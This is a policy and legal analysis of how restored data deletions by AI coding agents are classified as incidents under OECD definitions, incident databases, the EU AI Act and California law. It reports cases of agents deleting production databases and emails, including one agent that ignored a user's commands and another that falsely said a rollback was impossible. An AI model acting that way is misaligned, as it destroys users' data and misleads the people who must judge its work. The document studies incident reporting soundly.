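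Scottish judges disagreed about a similar case in September 2026. In the Sheriff Appeal Court's *Procurator Fiscal, Glasgow against Hannah Taylor and Catriona Roberts* (2026), two protesters had sprayed water-based red paint across about 20 metres of a university building's glass front, and the paint was no longer visible later that day. The prosecution offered no evidence of who had removed it, how, or at what cost, and the judges upheld the acquittals by two to one. The dissenting judge wrote that "Temporary damage is still damage" and that easy removal affects only how much damage there is. One judge in the majority agreed that damage need not be permanent but held that the prosecution had not proved this paint caused any. The other upheld the acquittals mainly because the prosecution had not challenged a separate finding about the protesters' intentions, and he left open whether damage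 has to reach some minimum.

Of the cases in that judgment, *HMA v Wilson* (1984) most resembles an outage. The defendant was accused of pressing an emergency stop button in a power station. Nothing broke, but the station failed to generate 12 million kilowatt hours of electricity, at a cost of £147,000. A majority of the High Court held that this financial loss could support a charge of malicious mischief, the Scottish common-law crime of damaging or interfering with another's property.

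### Damage and loss in American law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, distinguishes "damage" from "loss", which the near-miss argument treats as the same thing. According to *Civil Liability Under the CFAA*, "damage" covers anything that corrupts data, programs or systems or makes them unavailable. "Loss" covers any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring what was there before, as well as revenue lost because a service was interrupted.

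Read literally, the statute's definition of damage covers a deleted database as soon as its users can't reach it. A successful restoration ends the damage but adds to the loss, because somebody has to pay for the work. The statute, as GovInfo publishes it, contains one offence that requires intentional damage and another that requires both damage and loss, so a prosecutor can sometimes prove damage without pricing the repair.

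The parties in *United States v. Zeng* disputed that breadth. Foley's *Press Delete, Go Directly to Jail* (2018), a law firm's commentary, says that Zeng, an employee of a games company, erased his work laptop before returning it. The prosecution argued that deleting any information was damage, even if the deletion was not permanent or the information had no value. Zeng argued that the government had to prove that his employer could not get the information from another source, so a good copy elsewhere would mean there was no damage.

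The judge asked the government's lawyer whether it made her queasy that an employee could commit a federal felony by erasing files in a bad mood. His question shows why people resist a definition of damage that covers every deletion. He acquitted Zeng in December 2017 but gave no reasons, so the case doesn't establish that a spare copy prevents damage.

### The case against counting every undo

A similar worry supports the best argument for the near-miss label. Agents constantly make changes that someone soon reverses, and lost databases would be hard to find in a register of AI incidents that included them all. A coding agent may rewrite a file, see its tests fail, and restore the old version within seconds. If a firm had 1,000 developers and each of them, or their agents, undid ten such changes a day, the firm would add 2.5 million events to the register over 250 working days.

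Undoing mistakes is also part of how these tools are meant to work. Developers let an agent experiment because version control, which keeps earlier copies of every file, makes its mistakes easy to reverse. If the agent breaks something and the old copy is restored as planned, the agent and the safeguard together have worked as designed. Calling this an incident treats ordinary use as failure, and may discourage firms from reporting recoveries that others could learn from.

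This objection works against recording every reversed change, but it is less persuasive when a business was closed all day. The backup may have worked well, as a sprinkler does when it puts out a fire after one room has burned, but people still could not use the service until the restore was finished. Day-long outages are also far rarer than reverted edits, so including them would not add many records. The objection supports a threshold below which a repaired loss is too small to record.

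### From one second to one day

The invented cases below all end with the data exactly as it was.

| What happens | What restoration leaves behind | Worse off for a time? | Worse off overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a temporary file and restores it one second later | Nothing | No | No |
| An agent overwrites a shared spreadsheet, and a colleague brings back the old version | Two minutes of the colleague's time | Slightly | Slightly |
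| A shop's database disappears for ten minutes at 4 a.m.; no customer visits, and software restores it automatically | An entry in a log | No | No |
| The same thing happens at noon; 40 customers can't pay, and all return that evening | 40 interrupted purchases | Yes | The shop, hardly; the customers, a little |
| A clinic's allergy records disappear for ten minutes, and a doctor postpones a treatment | A delay for one patient | Yes | Depends on the patient |
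| A course platform goes offline for a day | Lost study time and the staff's work | Yes | Usually |

Inspecting the recovered data would not distinguish these cases. Duration is a better guide, but it would treat three very different ten-minute outages alike. A minimum monetary cost would not separate them properly either, because the clinic's delay might cost almost nothing and still matter most.

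For some penalties, the American statute reproduced in VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1030* (2018) requires losses of at least $5,000 within a year, or one of several other effects, such as physical injury or interference with a patient's treatment. A register's designer could partly follow this model by setting a minimum for cost and labour and waiving it when an outage affects health or safety. The amount would need regular revision. The Court of Appeal notes that a £5,000 limit in English law, which determines where a criminal damage case is tried, has not changed since 1995 despite nearly 30 years of inflation.

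A workable threshold might therefore be whether anyone who relied on the system found it unavailable when they needed it, or whether recovery took an appreciable amount of unplanned work. That would exclude the temporary file and the 4 a.m. outage. It would probably exclude the spreadsheet too, but only because two minutes is not appreciable. There is no natural boundary between two minutes and two hours, so whoever keeps the register has to choose one. A threshold for single events will also miss small losses that accumulate. If a firm's staff spend two minutes on each of 1,000 undos a day, they lose more than 33 hours of work, which would be better reported as a total than as 1,000 incidents.

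### Near miss, incident or a class of its own

These arguments leave three positions on a destructive action that took effect and that someone later reversed.

The first view is that full restoration makes the event a near miss. This is reasonable for the 4 a.m. outage, where nobody was worse off at any point. But it fits the course platform only if a lost day isn't harm, or if only harm to the data matters. It also makes the classification depend on when someone asks. On this view, the PocketOS deletion was an incident on Saturday, when the data seemed lost, and a near miss by Sunday night, although restoring the data did not change what customers experienced on Saturday.

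The second position counts the event as an incident if anyone was worse off, even temporarily, by more than the chosen threshold. Recovery then reduces the incident's severity. English criminal courts treat damage in roughly this way. In a 2001 sentencing appeal reproduced by Crimeline, for example, the lower court had taken into account that only straightforward repair was needed. This position fits the philosophical accounts best, since a day-long outage can count as a harm under nearly all of them. Its practical drawback is that a day offline and a permanently lost television season would each add one to the count of incidents, and many readers look only at the count.

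The third position puts repaired harm in its own class, between near misses and lasting losses. Readers could then see how often recovery limited the damage, and could still add the class to either of the others if they preferred. A separate class also suits cases where one deletion involves both an actual harm and a near miss. The course platform was offline for a day, which was an actual harm, and it nearly lost its records permanently, which was a near miss. However, this position also requires a line between full and partial restoration, and firms would be tempted to claim the milder label before anyone had checked the data.

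## How the OECD definitions treat harm that was later repaired

Under the OECD's definitions, a deletion that closes a business for a day is an incident even if someone later restores all the data. The definitions don't address repair directly, but their wording clearly supports this reading. They are much less clear about how to grade such an incident, or whether a deletion counts as one if someone reverses it before anybody needs the data.

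*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm. A serious incident involves a more severe form of the same harms.

| Kind of harm | AI incident | Serious AI incident |
|---|---|---|
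| Health | Injury or other harm to the health of a person or group | Death, or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Violation of human rights, or breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | A serious violation or breach |
| Property, communities or the environment | Harm | Serious harm |

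A hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" an AI incident. A serious hazard could plausibly lead to a serious incident or an AI disaster. An AI disaster disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards because a near miss could have led to an incident.

The OECD describes all of these definitions as drafts and leaves each jurisdiction to decide what counts as serious. Their exact wording therefore can't be relied on as much as a statute's, although the OECD's reporting framework and incident monitor both use the definitions.

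### A restored deletion, clause by clause

The DataTalks.Club outage is a good test case because AWS recovered the data and Grigorev described how the outage affected him. His agent ran the destructive command, which was a use of an AI system and arguably also a malfunction. He had let it go ahead, so someone might say he caused the outage himself.

The OECD definition of an AI incident includes harm that an AI system leads to indirectly, which largely answers the objection that a human operator was at fault. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists operator error, including incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring, among the indirect links between an AI system and an incident. Amazon's defence of its Kiro agent, that an engineer's role had overly broad permissions, would therefore not exclude the Cost Explorer interruption from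 the definition.

The clauses on health, infrastructure and rights fit the DataTalks.Club outage poorly. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, but fearing for an hour and a half that the data was gone is hardly an injury. A course website isn't critical infrastructure by any usual standard, although a bank's payment records might be, since some countries include the financial system. Whether the clause on rights applies would depend on local law. If a law obliged the site to keep students' personal records available, the outage might have breached it, and restoring the records would not necessarily cure the breach.

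The clause on property and communities fits Grigorev's case much better. Perset and Aranda include financial harm and damage to an organisation's reputation under harm to property. Grigorev's cloud bill rose by about 10%, and he was still paying the extra after the data was restored. Perset and Aranda also describe a community as people who live in the same place or share a characteristic or activity, so the students on a course might count as one.

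It is unclear whether the OECD's definition covers the loss of unpaid time. A student who lost an evening's study lost no money, and the lost time may not count as harm to a community. If the outage had cost Grigorev no money, the case for calling it an incident would have rested largely on whether such time counts. The kind of harm can therefore matter more under the definition than how long the harm lasted.

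The OECD definition of an AI incident does not require the harm to last. The best evidence is the infrastructure clause, which requires only a disruption for an ordinary incident but an irreversible disruption for a serious one. The word "irreversible" would be redundant if a disruption had to be permanent to count at all.

The OECD definition of an incident also sets no minimum amount of harm. Perset and Aranda write that they intend serious incidents to be substantial and material, which implies that ordinary ones need not be. Read literally, the definition would cover a paid employee spending two minutes restoring a spreadsheet.

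In the OECD's *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) surveyed definitions from other fields. They warned that severity terms are vague without numbers, but that numerical thresholds can be arbitrary and hard to compare between countries. They also described a scale from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology whose lowest grade, "negligible", covers minor inconvenience or expense that is easily remedied. The OECD definitions have no such grade, so anyone who applies them to agents has to add a threshold.

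### Where reversibility comes in

Perset and Aranda mention reversibility in an annex that lists eleven dimensions of harm, including whether the harm materialised, its severity and its timeframe. Under this scheme, a day-long outage is an actual, reversible harm. Calling it a near miss because the data was restored confuses whether the harm was reversible with whether it materialised.

The annex, compiled from more than 30 frameworks and laws, illustrates the thinking about harm behind the definitions but doesn't set a rule. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an article introducing the definitions, also lists reversibility and says that complete definitions should capture all aspects of harm. The definitions themselves refer to reversibility only in the infrastructure clauses for serious incidents and serious hazards. The wording of the serious incident clause follows a draft of the EU's AI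 Act.

The word "irreversible" in the infrastructure clause means that recovery can affect whether an event is graded as a serious incident. Suppose an agent deletes the database behind a national payment network, and engineers restore everything after two days. The disruption was serious, but on the natural reading it wasn't irreversible because it ended, so the infrastructure clause doesn't make it a serious incident. If shops lost millions in sales, however, the same event could still be a serious incident under the property clause, which doesn't mention reversibility.

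"Irreversible disruption" could mean that the service never returns, in which case the clause covers almost nothing, because nearly every outage ends. It could also mean that some consequences can't be undone, which would cover any outage in which people missed something that mattered. Perset and Aranda don't say which meaning they intend.

Drafters can specify in a few words whether a definition covers harm that was later repaired. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which Perset and colleagues quoted in 2023, counts a "temporary or permanent serious deterioration" of someone's health as a serious incident. They also quoted a definition from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, in which a cybersecurity event becomes an incident when its impact on an organisation creates a need for response and recovery. Under that definition, having to restore a database is a reason to call its deletion an incident.

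For most agent deletions, the grader has to judge how serious the harm was under the property clause. The clause concerns the harm that an event leads to, so the grader should count everything people suffered, including before the data was restored, and not only the final state of the database. Recovery still matters because it limits the total harm. At PocketOS, it probably kept the harm to a weekend of disruption instead of the permanent loss of three months of reservations, which might well have been serious for a small firm.

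The OECD's scale has only two grades of actual harm below a disaster, which is too few to show most differences between repaired and permanent harm. A day's outage at a course site would be an ordinary incident, and the permanent loss of one person's photographs on Google Antigravity probably would be too, so a register that used only these grades would not distinguish them.

Perset and Aranda add that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one, which is why the definition includes a series of events. If a firm's agents took its booking system down for an hour every week, the outages might eventually qualify, even if the system was cleanly restored each time.

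### Data restored before anyone needed it

The hardest case is one in which an agent deletes a shop's database and software restores it ten minutes later, before any customer has visited. Whether the OECD's definition covers this depends on what "harm to property" means.

If the data is property, the agent destroyed property at 4 a.m., and the restoration ten minutes later repaired a harm that had already happened. The event would be an incident, though a very small one. If harm to property instead means a setback to its owner, there was no harm, because the owner suffered no setback.

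Perset and Aranda don't say whether data is property. Their inclusion of financial and reputational harm favours the second reading, because both are setbacks to someone's interests. They also describe actual harm as a risk that has materialised, and the usual risks of losing a database are lost sales, lost records and extra work, none of which occurred here. A hazard therefore seems the better label. That would change if the software had woken an engineer who charged for the call-out, because the charge would be a financial harm and the definitions set no minimum that would exclude it.

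An event counts as a hazard only if harm was plausible. Harm was plausible at the shop if the backup might have failed or if the same deletion could easily have happened at noon. When an agent deleted a temporary file that nobody would have missed, there was no plausible harm, so that event is neither an incident nor a hazard.

The OECD's experts once had a narrower idea of a near miss, which would have made the shop's case harder to classify. In their 2023 survey, Perset and colleagues described a near miss as an event in which an AI system almost caused harm and circumstance, not a safety measure, prevented it. Their example was a self-driving car that fails to stop at a junction and hits nobody. The shop's case involved both, since the early hour was a circumstance and the automatic restoration was a safety measure. PocketOS would have been no easier to classify, because Railway's hidden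 copy was lucky from Crane's side but Railway had made it deliberately.

The experts had also ranked near misses between hazards and incidents, but later merged near misses into hazards because they found it hard to determine objectively when an event had come close to causing harm. The 2024 definition doesn't repeat the condition about safety measures, so a harmless deletion can be a near miss whether a backup or luck prevented the harm.

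### An incident and a serious hazard at once

Under the OECD's definitions, a record-keeper could call the deletion at PocketOS both an incident and a serious hazard. It meets the definition of an incident because it caused limited harm in the form of disruption and unplanned work. It also meets the definition of a serious hazard because it could plausibly have led to serious harm to property if Railway had kept no copy. The definition of a hazard doesn't exclude events that have already caused some harm.

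The annex gives hazards as an example of harm that has not materialised, and the 2023 survey's tentative definition referred to a possible harm that "has yet to occur". Both suggest that an event stops being a hazard once it causes harm.

But the two labels can refer to different harms, "incident" to the outage that occurred and "serious hazard" to the permanent loss of the bookings, which didn't. Refusing the second label would also be strange, because a deletion that nearly ruined a firm but harmed nobody would be a serious hazard, while one that nearly ruined the firm and also closed it for a day would be only an ordinary incident.

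The 2025 reporting framework supports using both labels. Perset and colleagues require anyone who reports an event to rate its severity as a hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster or "other", and they allow more than one choice. They don't explain why, and they may have had a series of separate events in mind, but the form can record a minor incident and a serious hazard together.

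### What the reporting framework asks

The framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, information about the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. In an optional question, the person reporting can quantify the harm under categories for economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people or organisations affected, and compensation.

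None of the criteria is designed to capture recovery. The closest is an optional question about actions taken, where the reporter can choose prevention, mitigation, ceasing, remediation or "other" and explain the choice. "Remediation" could mean restoring a database, but also apologising to customers or fixing the software. The form has no question about whether the remedy worked.

The form also has no field for an end date, only for the date of the first known occurrence, so nobody can calculate from it how long a service was down. It has a field for economic losses but doesn't specify whether to subtract refunds and other recoveries. In 2024 Perset and Aranda expected the framework to address the reversibility and timeframe of harm, but neither is among the 29 criteria.

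Someone reporting the PocketOS case might therefore tick "incident" and "serious hazard", give the type of harm as economic, and choose "remediation". The two-day wait, the three-month-old copy and Railway's recovery of the data would have to go in the free-text answers. A researcher comparing hundreds of reports by their tick-boxes alone couldn't tell whether a lost database had been recovered.

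Governments can improve on this, because Perset and colleagues allow other reporting forms to adjust the criteria, for example by making more of them mandatory. They built the framework by selecting from 88 candidate criteria in four existing schemes, one of which covers product recalls. This may partly explain the omission, since the owner of a recalled product doesn't usually get the same item back unharmed within days.

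### How the monitor labels agents' deletions

The OECD also runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a public collection of events reported in the news. Language models write the entries and choose the labels. Each entry carries a notice against reporting its contents as the official views of the OECD or its member countries. The entries are therefore good evidence of how language models apply the definitions to news reports, but not of what the OECD thinks.

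The OECD monitor's explanation for *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* cites "permanent data loss and operational disruption". By Lemkin's own account, the data loss was not permanent, because his rollback worked. The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1152*, the Japanese version of an entry in a separate collection run by a non-profit, describes the recovery as delayed, although it also refers to serious data loss. The operational disruption can still justify the incident label, since Lemkin was without his records for about a day, but the explanation would give readers the wrong idea of what happened.

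The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* groups several users' complaints from 2026. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* describes one complaint of this kind, from the investor Matt Shumer, who reported that an agent had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is about Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta and lost hundreds of emails to an agent that ignored her commands.

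| Deletion | Label | Main grounds in the monitor | What became of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Incident | Permanent data loss and disruption | Rollback restored it |
| DataTalks.Club | Incident | A deleted production database and "operational harm" | AWS recovered it in about a day |
| PocketOS | Incident | Lost reservations and customer records; harm "realized, not just potential" | Railway recovered it in about two days |
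| OpenClaw emails | Incident | Emails deleted without consent; disruption | The entry doesn't mention it |
| GPT-5.6 deletions | Incident | Files and whole databases deleted; harm to users and businesses | The entry doesn't mention it |

The monitor labels cases the same way whether the data was restored or apparently lost. This agrees with the OECD's definition, but the explanations for the labels mostly treat deletion itself as the harm and include no reasoning about temporary harm. The explanation for the OpenClaw emails counts deletion without consent as harm to property and doesn't address whether Yue could have retrieved the messages from a backup or a trash folder. A model using the same reasoning would probably label the shop's 4 a.m. deletion an incident too.

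Some of the OECD monitor's reasoning is careless. It places the DataTalks.Club deletion in "a critical infrastructure context", presumably because Grigorev's agent was managing servers and networks, which engineers call infrastructure. The severity field in the GPT-5.6 entry reads "AI incident", although the explanation describes agents deleting whole operational databases. If some of those databases were never recovered, their owners might reasonably have expected the higher grade.

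The monitor uses similar language for agent deletions that really were permanent. The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) and *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) both describe "irreversible data loss". That fits the Antigravity user's account of his failed recovery attempts. But the monitor also used "permanent" for Replit, so a reader can't rely on such words without checking the underlying reports.

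### Whether recovery changes a label

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor labels events, as of September 2025. Event Registry, a news service, groups articles about the same event. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, uses a summary to sort the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article in the same way, and if the labels disagree, the event takes the most common one. In the OECD's example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard because two of its three articles are classified as hazards.

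When an event enters the monitor, another model, o3-mini, uses three articles from prominent outlets to write the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm. The system adds more articles for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably end up as a separate event.

A majority vote among articles is a weak test of whether data was recovered. Reporters often work from the same post, so ten articles may repeat one person's early belief, and a single later article with the correct outcome would be outvoted. The vote also only decides between the labels, so it doesn't correct a summary that gives the right label for the wrong reason.

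The PocketOS entry might leave out the recovery because Crane announced it a day after his Saturday post, which described a business running on an old backup. Timing doesn't explain the other two restored cases. Grigorev's postmortem described both the deletion and the restoration, and Lemkin posted about his successful rollback on 19 July 2025, before Fortune (2025) reported the deletion on 23 July. In these two cases, either the articles or the model left out the recovery.

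The OECD describes no step for revising a label or summary after a recovery, and the Replit entry still referred to permanent loss more than a year later. Revision is possible, because the OECD was relabelling events from before November 2024 to match its newer method. But allowing more time might not help much by itself. IANS Research's *I Violated Every Principle* (2026), dated 4 May, still described PocketOS as having significant data gaps eight days after Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

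A late article could also create a duplicate entry. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026) is a second entry about the same email deletion, which it combines with a security flaw. If a newspaper reported a month later that someone had recovered deleted data, the monitor might record a new event and leave the old one unchanged.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) studies companies' risk disclosures using several incident collections. It treats records dated up to 45 days apart as possible reports of one incident, and it counts later developments such as lawsuits and recalls as part of that incident. A recovery could reasonably count as such a development. The study also uses a model to drop any monitor event that involved no actual harm. The model works from a summary, and its instructions don't mention repaired harm, so it might keep or drop an event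 in which deleted data was restored, depending on how the summary describes it.

These errors can inflate counts of harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database to set a lower bound, on the reasoning that the true amount of harm can't be less than what these collections record. That is sound only if the recorded harm happened. A count of permanent data losses caused by agents, if based on the monitor's summaries, would include two that never occurred, from the Replit and DataTalks.Club entries. The paper recommends starting with a precise question about who was at risk and which harm to count. Asking separately about outages and permanent losses would at least require the analyst to check which occurred.

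The monitor doesn't seem to have labelled any deletion by an agent as a hazard. The closest entry is the OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), about a security company's warning that careless use of agents "could plausibly lead to future security breaches and operational disruptions", but no agent had deleted anything in that case. The lack of a hazard label is weak evidence of how the monitor would classify a deletion that someone reversed before anyone needed the data, because the monitor depends on news coverage, and few newspapers would report that a shop's database was missing for ten minutes overnight.

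## How AI incident databases and laws draw the line

The OECD's definitions are not binding, and incident databases and laws use their own. If an AI agent deletes data that is later restored, the same event can count as an incident in an incident database and a breach under data protection law, yet fall outside an AI law. Some of these rules only classify events, while others require someone to report them.

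An invented case, loosely modelled on PocketOS, makes the rules easier to compare. A European firm that takes bookings for car rental offices uses a coding agent. At 15:00 on a Friday, the agent deletes the live database, which holds the names and reservations of 20,000 customers. The booking service stays down until 15:00 on Sunday, when the hosting company restores every record from a copy that the firm didn't know existed. Nobody gets hurt, and the firm estimates its overtime and lost sales at €30,000.

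### Harm and near harm

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the working definition that the database's editors use. An incident is an "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system and affects people, property or the environment. The booking firm's deletion qualifies as a harm because of the lost weekend and as a near harm because the firm narrowly escaped permanent loss, so an editor doesn't have to choose between the two.

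The incident database has a separate category, "issues", for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. Paeth and colleagues planned to align this category with the OECD's "hazards". The two systems would still classify near misses differently, because the OECD counts them as hazards and the incident database counts them as incidents. The incident database's example of a near miss is a report of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The ten-minute disappearance of the shop's database at 4 a.m. could therefore be an incident in the incident database and a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

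In *Incident 1152*, its entry on the Replit deletion, the AI Incident Database lists the allegedly harmed parties as SaaStr, Lemkin, the end users of SaaStr's database and developers who use Replit in production. There is little evidence that the last two groups were harmed, since the published accounts mention nobody but Lemkin who needed the records. Like the Japanese version, the description mentions a delayed recovery and a loss of data but not that the data was restored.

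The Replit entry's structured fields describe only the cause of the event. They were filled in by machine using a taxonomy developed at MIT, and they record that an AI system caused the event unintentionally, after deployment, through a lack of capability or robustness. A taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates harm that has occurred from harm that may occur, but by 2024 annotators had applied it to only 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents, and it has not been applied to the Replit entry. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that classifies incidents and rates their severity in separate steps.

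The database also groups later events, called "variants", under the first incident of their kind if they share the same causes and AI system and cause similar harms. Suppose an agent deletes two customers' databases through the same fault, and the host can restore only one. The shared cause suggests a single entry, but the harms are hardly similar if one customer loses a weekend and the other loses its business. Grouping the two events would hide the difference that recovery made.

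*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a CSET proposal for mandatory reporting, would require reporters to choose between "incident" and "near miss". Harm occurs in an incident, while in a near miss it nearly occurs but chance prevents it or somebody intercepts it. One of the paper's examples of an incident is a fake image of an explosion at a US government building that briefly makes the stock market dip. The dip counts as harm even though it soon ends, and a weekend without bookings should count for the same reason. A backup that takes two days to restore intercepts only the permanent loss, because the outage has already affected people by then.

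Dixon and Frase count recovery as part of severity. One factor is "remediability", the ability to restore the people affected to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Recovering every record wouldn't establish that for a traveller who missed a flight. Remediability could also overlook the time people lost before they recovered, but a second factor covers this by measuring how long they experienced the harm. Dixon and Frase also want an end date and a list of existing safeguards, so their form could show a two-day outage that could only be described in free text on the OECD's form. They don't propose a severity scale.

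*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) sets out a related scheme, drawing on reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries. One of the scheme's seven dimensions is how far a risk materialised. A hazard is a flawed condition in a system, and a situation arises when that flaw is exposed to the outside world. Near misses and harm events come next. At the booking firm, a token with excessive permissions would be a hazard, connecting the agent to live storage would create a situation, and the deletion would be a harm event. The scale has no further step for harm that is later undone.

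Wei and Heim's high-profile cases of harm include an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. This is probably the Replit deletion, which some headlines described as the loss of a codebase. If so, they counted it as harm even though Lemkin had recovered his data. But they define a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but "did not ultimately result in harm", so a firm might argue that a deletion was a near miss if the data was restored.

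### Serious and irreversible harm

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar. It defines only "serious" incidents, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the definition in Article 3(49) unchanged. An incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
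- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The infrastructure clause closely matches the OECD's definition of a serious incident, which doesn't specify what "irreversible" means. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives as examples disruption that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or destroys specialised equipment, contamination of water, soil or air, and the loss of a satellite. Damage to a rail junction or power substation counts if repairing or replacing it would take years. So does the loss of essential records, such as patient data or financial transactions, that "cannot be reliably restored or reconstructed".

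All of these concern an asset that stays lost or takes a very long time to replace, and none covers people who missed something important during an outage that has since ended. The draft therefore supports a reading in which an event falls outside the infrastructure clause once the infrastructure is restored, however much people suffered in the meantime. The word "reconstructed" widens this exception, because a loss of patient records would count as reversible even if a hospital's staff had to spend two months retyping them from paper.

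"Reliably" is harder to interpret because the answer can depend on when the damage is judged. The booking firm got everything back, but only because its host had kept a copy that the firm didn't know about, so on Friday evening nobody at the firm could have relied on getting the records back. The draft's reporting deadline partly deals with this uncertainty. A provider must report an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning of it, and should submit an initial report if it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible. If the booking system were critical infrastructure and its AI provider learned of the deletion at once, the two days would run out just as the data returned.

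The European Commission's draft treats property differently. It calls damage serious if the property becomes unusable for its intended purpose. The considerations it lists include permanence (including whether someone can restore the property), repair costs, and effects on people's livelihoods and related operations. Restoring the booking database would count strongly against "serious harm to property", but wouldn't rule it out. The draft also suggests that the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price, which makes sense for a machine but not for a database that a firm built itself, because it has no purchase price.

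Temporary harm to health can be enough to make an event a serious incident. The draft includes temporary impairment of a body function and medical treatment to prevent it. If an agent deleted a clinic's allergy records and a patient needed emergency treatment as a result, the event would be a serious incident even if the records were restored that evening. Under the same definition, then, recovery can remove the duty to report an infrastructure failure, weigh against reporting property damage, and make no difference in a medical case.

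Most restored deletions would fall below all of these thresholds. The draft lists "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, so what happened at the booking firm that weekend could be an incident in the ordinary sense. The Act does not define "incident" or require such incidents to be reported.

The draft also treats an AI system as the cause of harm only when the system was used in line with its intended purpose or misused in a way the provider could reasonably foresee. The OECD's framework includes operators' errors more freely. Grigorev ran his agent in a mode that skipped permission checks. Since the tool offered that mode, its maker would struggle to call his choice unforeseeable, but a provider could still dispute causation more easily under the draft than under the OECD's wording.

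Providers must also inform the authority before investigating a serious incident in a way that alters the AI system and might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include modified log files and configuration. A checkpoint rollback on Replit returns the agent's memory to an earlier state along with the project's files, so it could erase evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Copying the logs before rolling back would avoid a conflict with this rule.

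The Commission published the draft for consultation in September 2025. It had not published a final version by the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, so the draft's explanation of "irreversible" may still change.

### Which of these laws reach a coding agent

The reporting duty in Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. These are mainly systems for listed uses (such as recruitment, credit assessment and law enforcement) and safety components of regulated products. A general coding agent fits neither category, and the nearest listed use is as a safety component in critical infrastructure, which includes some digital infrastructure.

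The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrow that route. A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or service efficiency from those with a "safety function". An agent sold to automate server maintenance would normally be excluded. But the amended definition still covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, so an agent that a power company deployed on its control systems might qualify.

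Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act as a whole has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules that make a system high-risk start only on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Article 73, which requires incident reporting, isn't among the postponed provisions, so it formally applies already, but it probably covers no high-risk systems until those dates. Pinsent Masons, a law firm writing before the amendments became law, counted incident reporting among the duties facing delay. Once the duty takes practical effect, providers under the exclusive competence of the EU's AI Office will report to it, as Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains, and other providers will report to national authorities.

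A coding agent may come under the Act sooner through the model inside it. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The voluntary general-purpose AI code of practice sets out how they can meet this and other duties, and the Commission published a separate reporting template for these models in November 2025. The booking firm and the maker of the coding tool would have no such duty unless they also provided such a model. The model's provider would have to report the damage to the booking database only if it counted as a serious incident, which it probably doesn't because the database was restored.

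California's SB 53 also applies to developers of frontier models, and its thresholds are far higher. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, put them at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. The booking firm's €30,000 is far below the damage threshold, and losing the database for good wouldn't have brought it much closer, so recovery makes no difference to the result.

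One of the law's triggers, which can apply without confirmed harm, covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. This does not seem to cover Replit's agent wrongly telling Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin was a customer of the platform, not the model's developer, and the false answer seems to have been an error rather than an attempt to escape anyone's control.

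### Loss of availability

Cybersecurity and data protection law, by contrast, treat losing access to data as an incident or breach in itself, so a firm can't avoid that classification by restoring the data.

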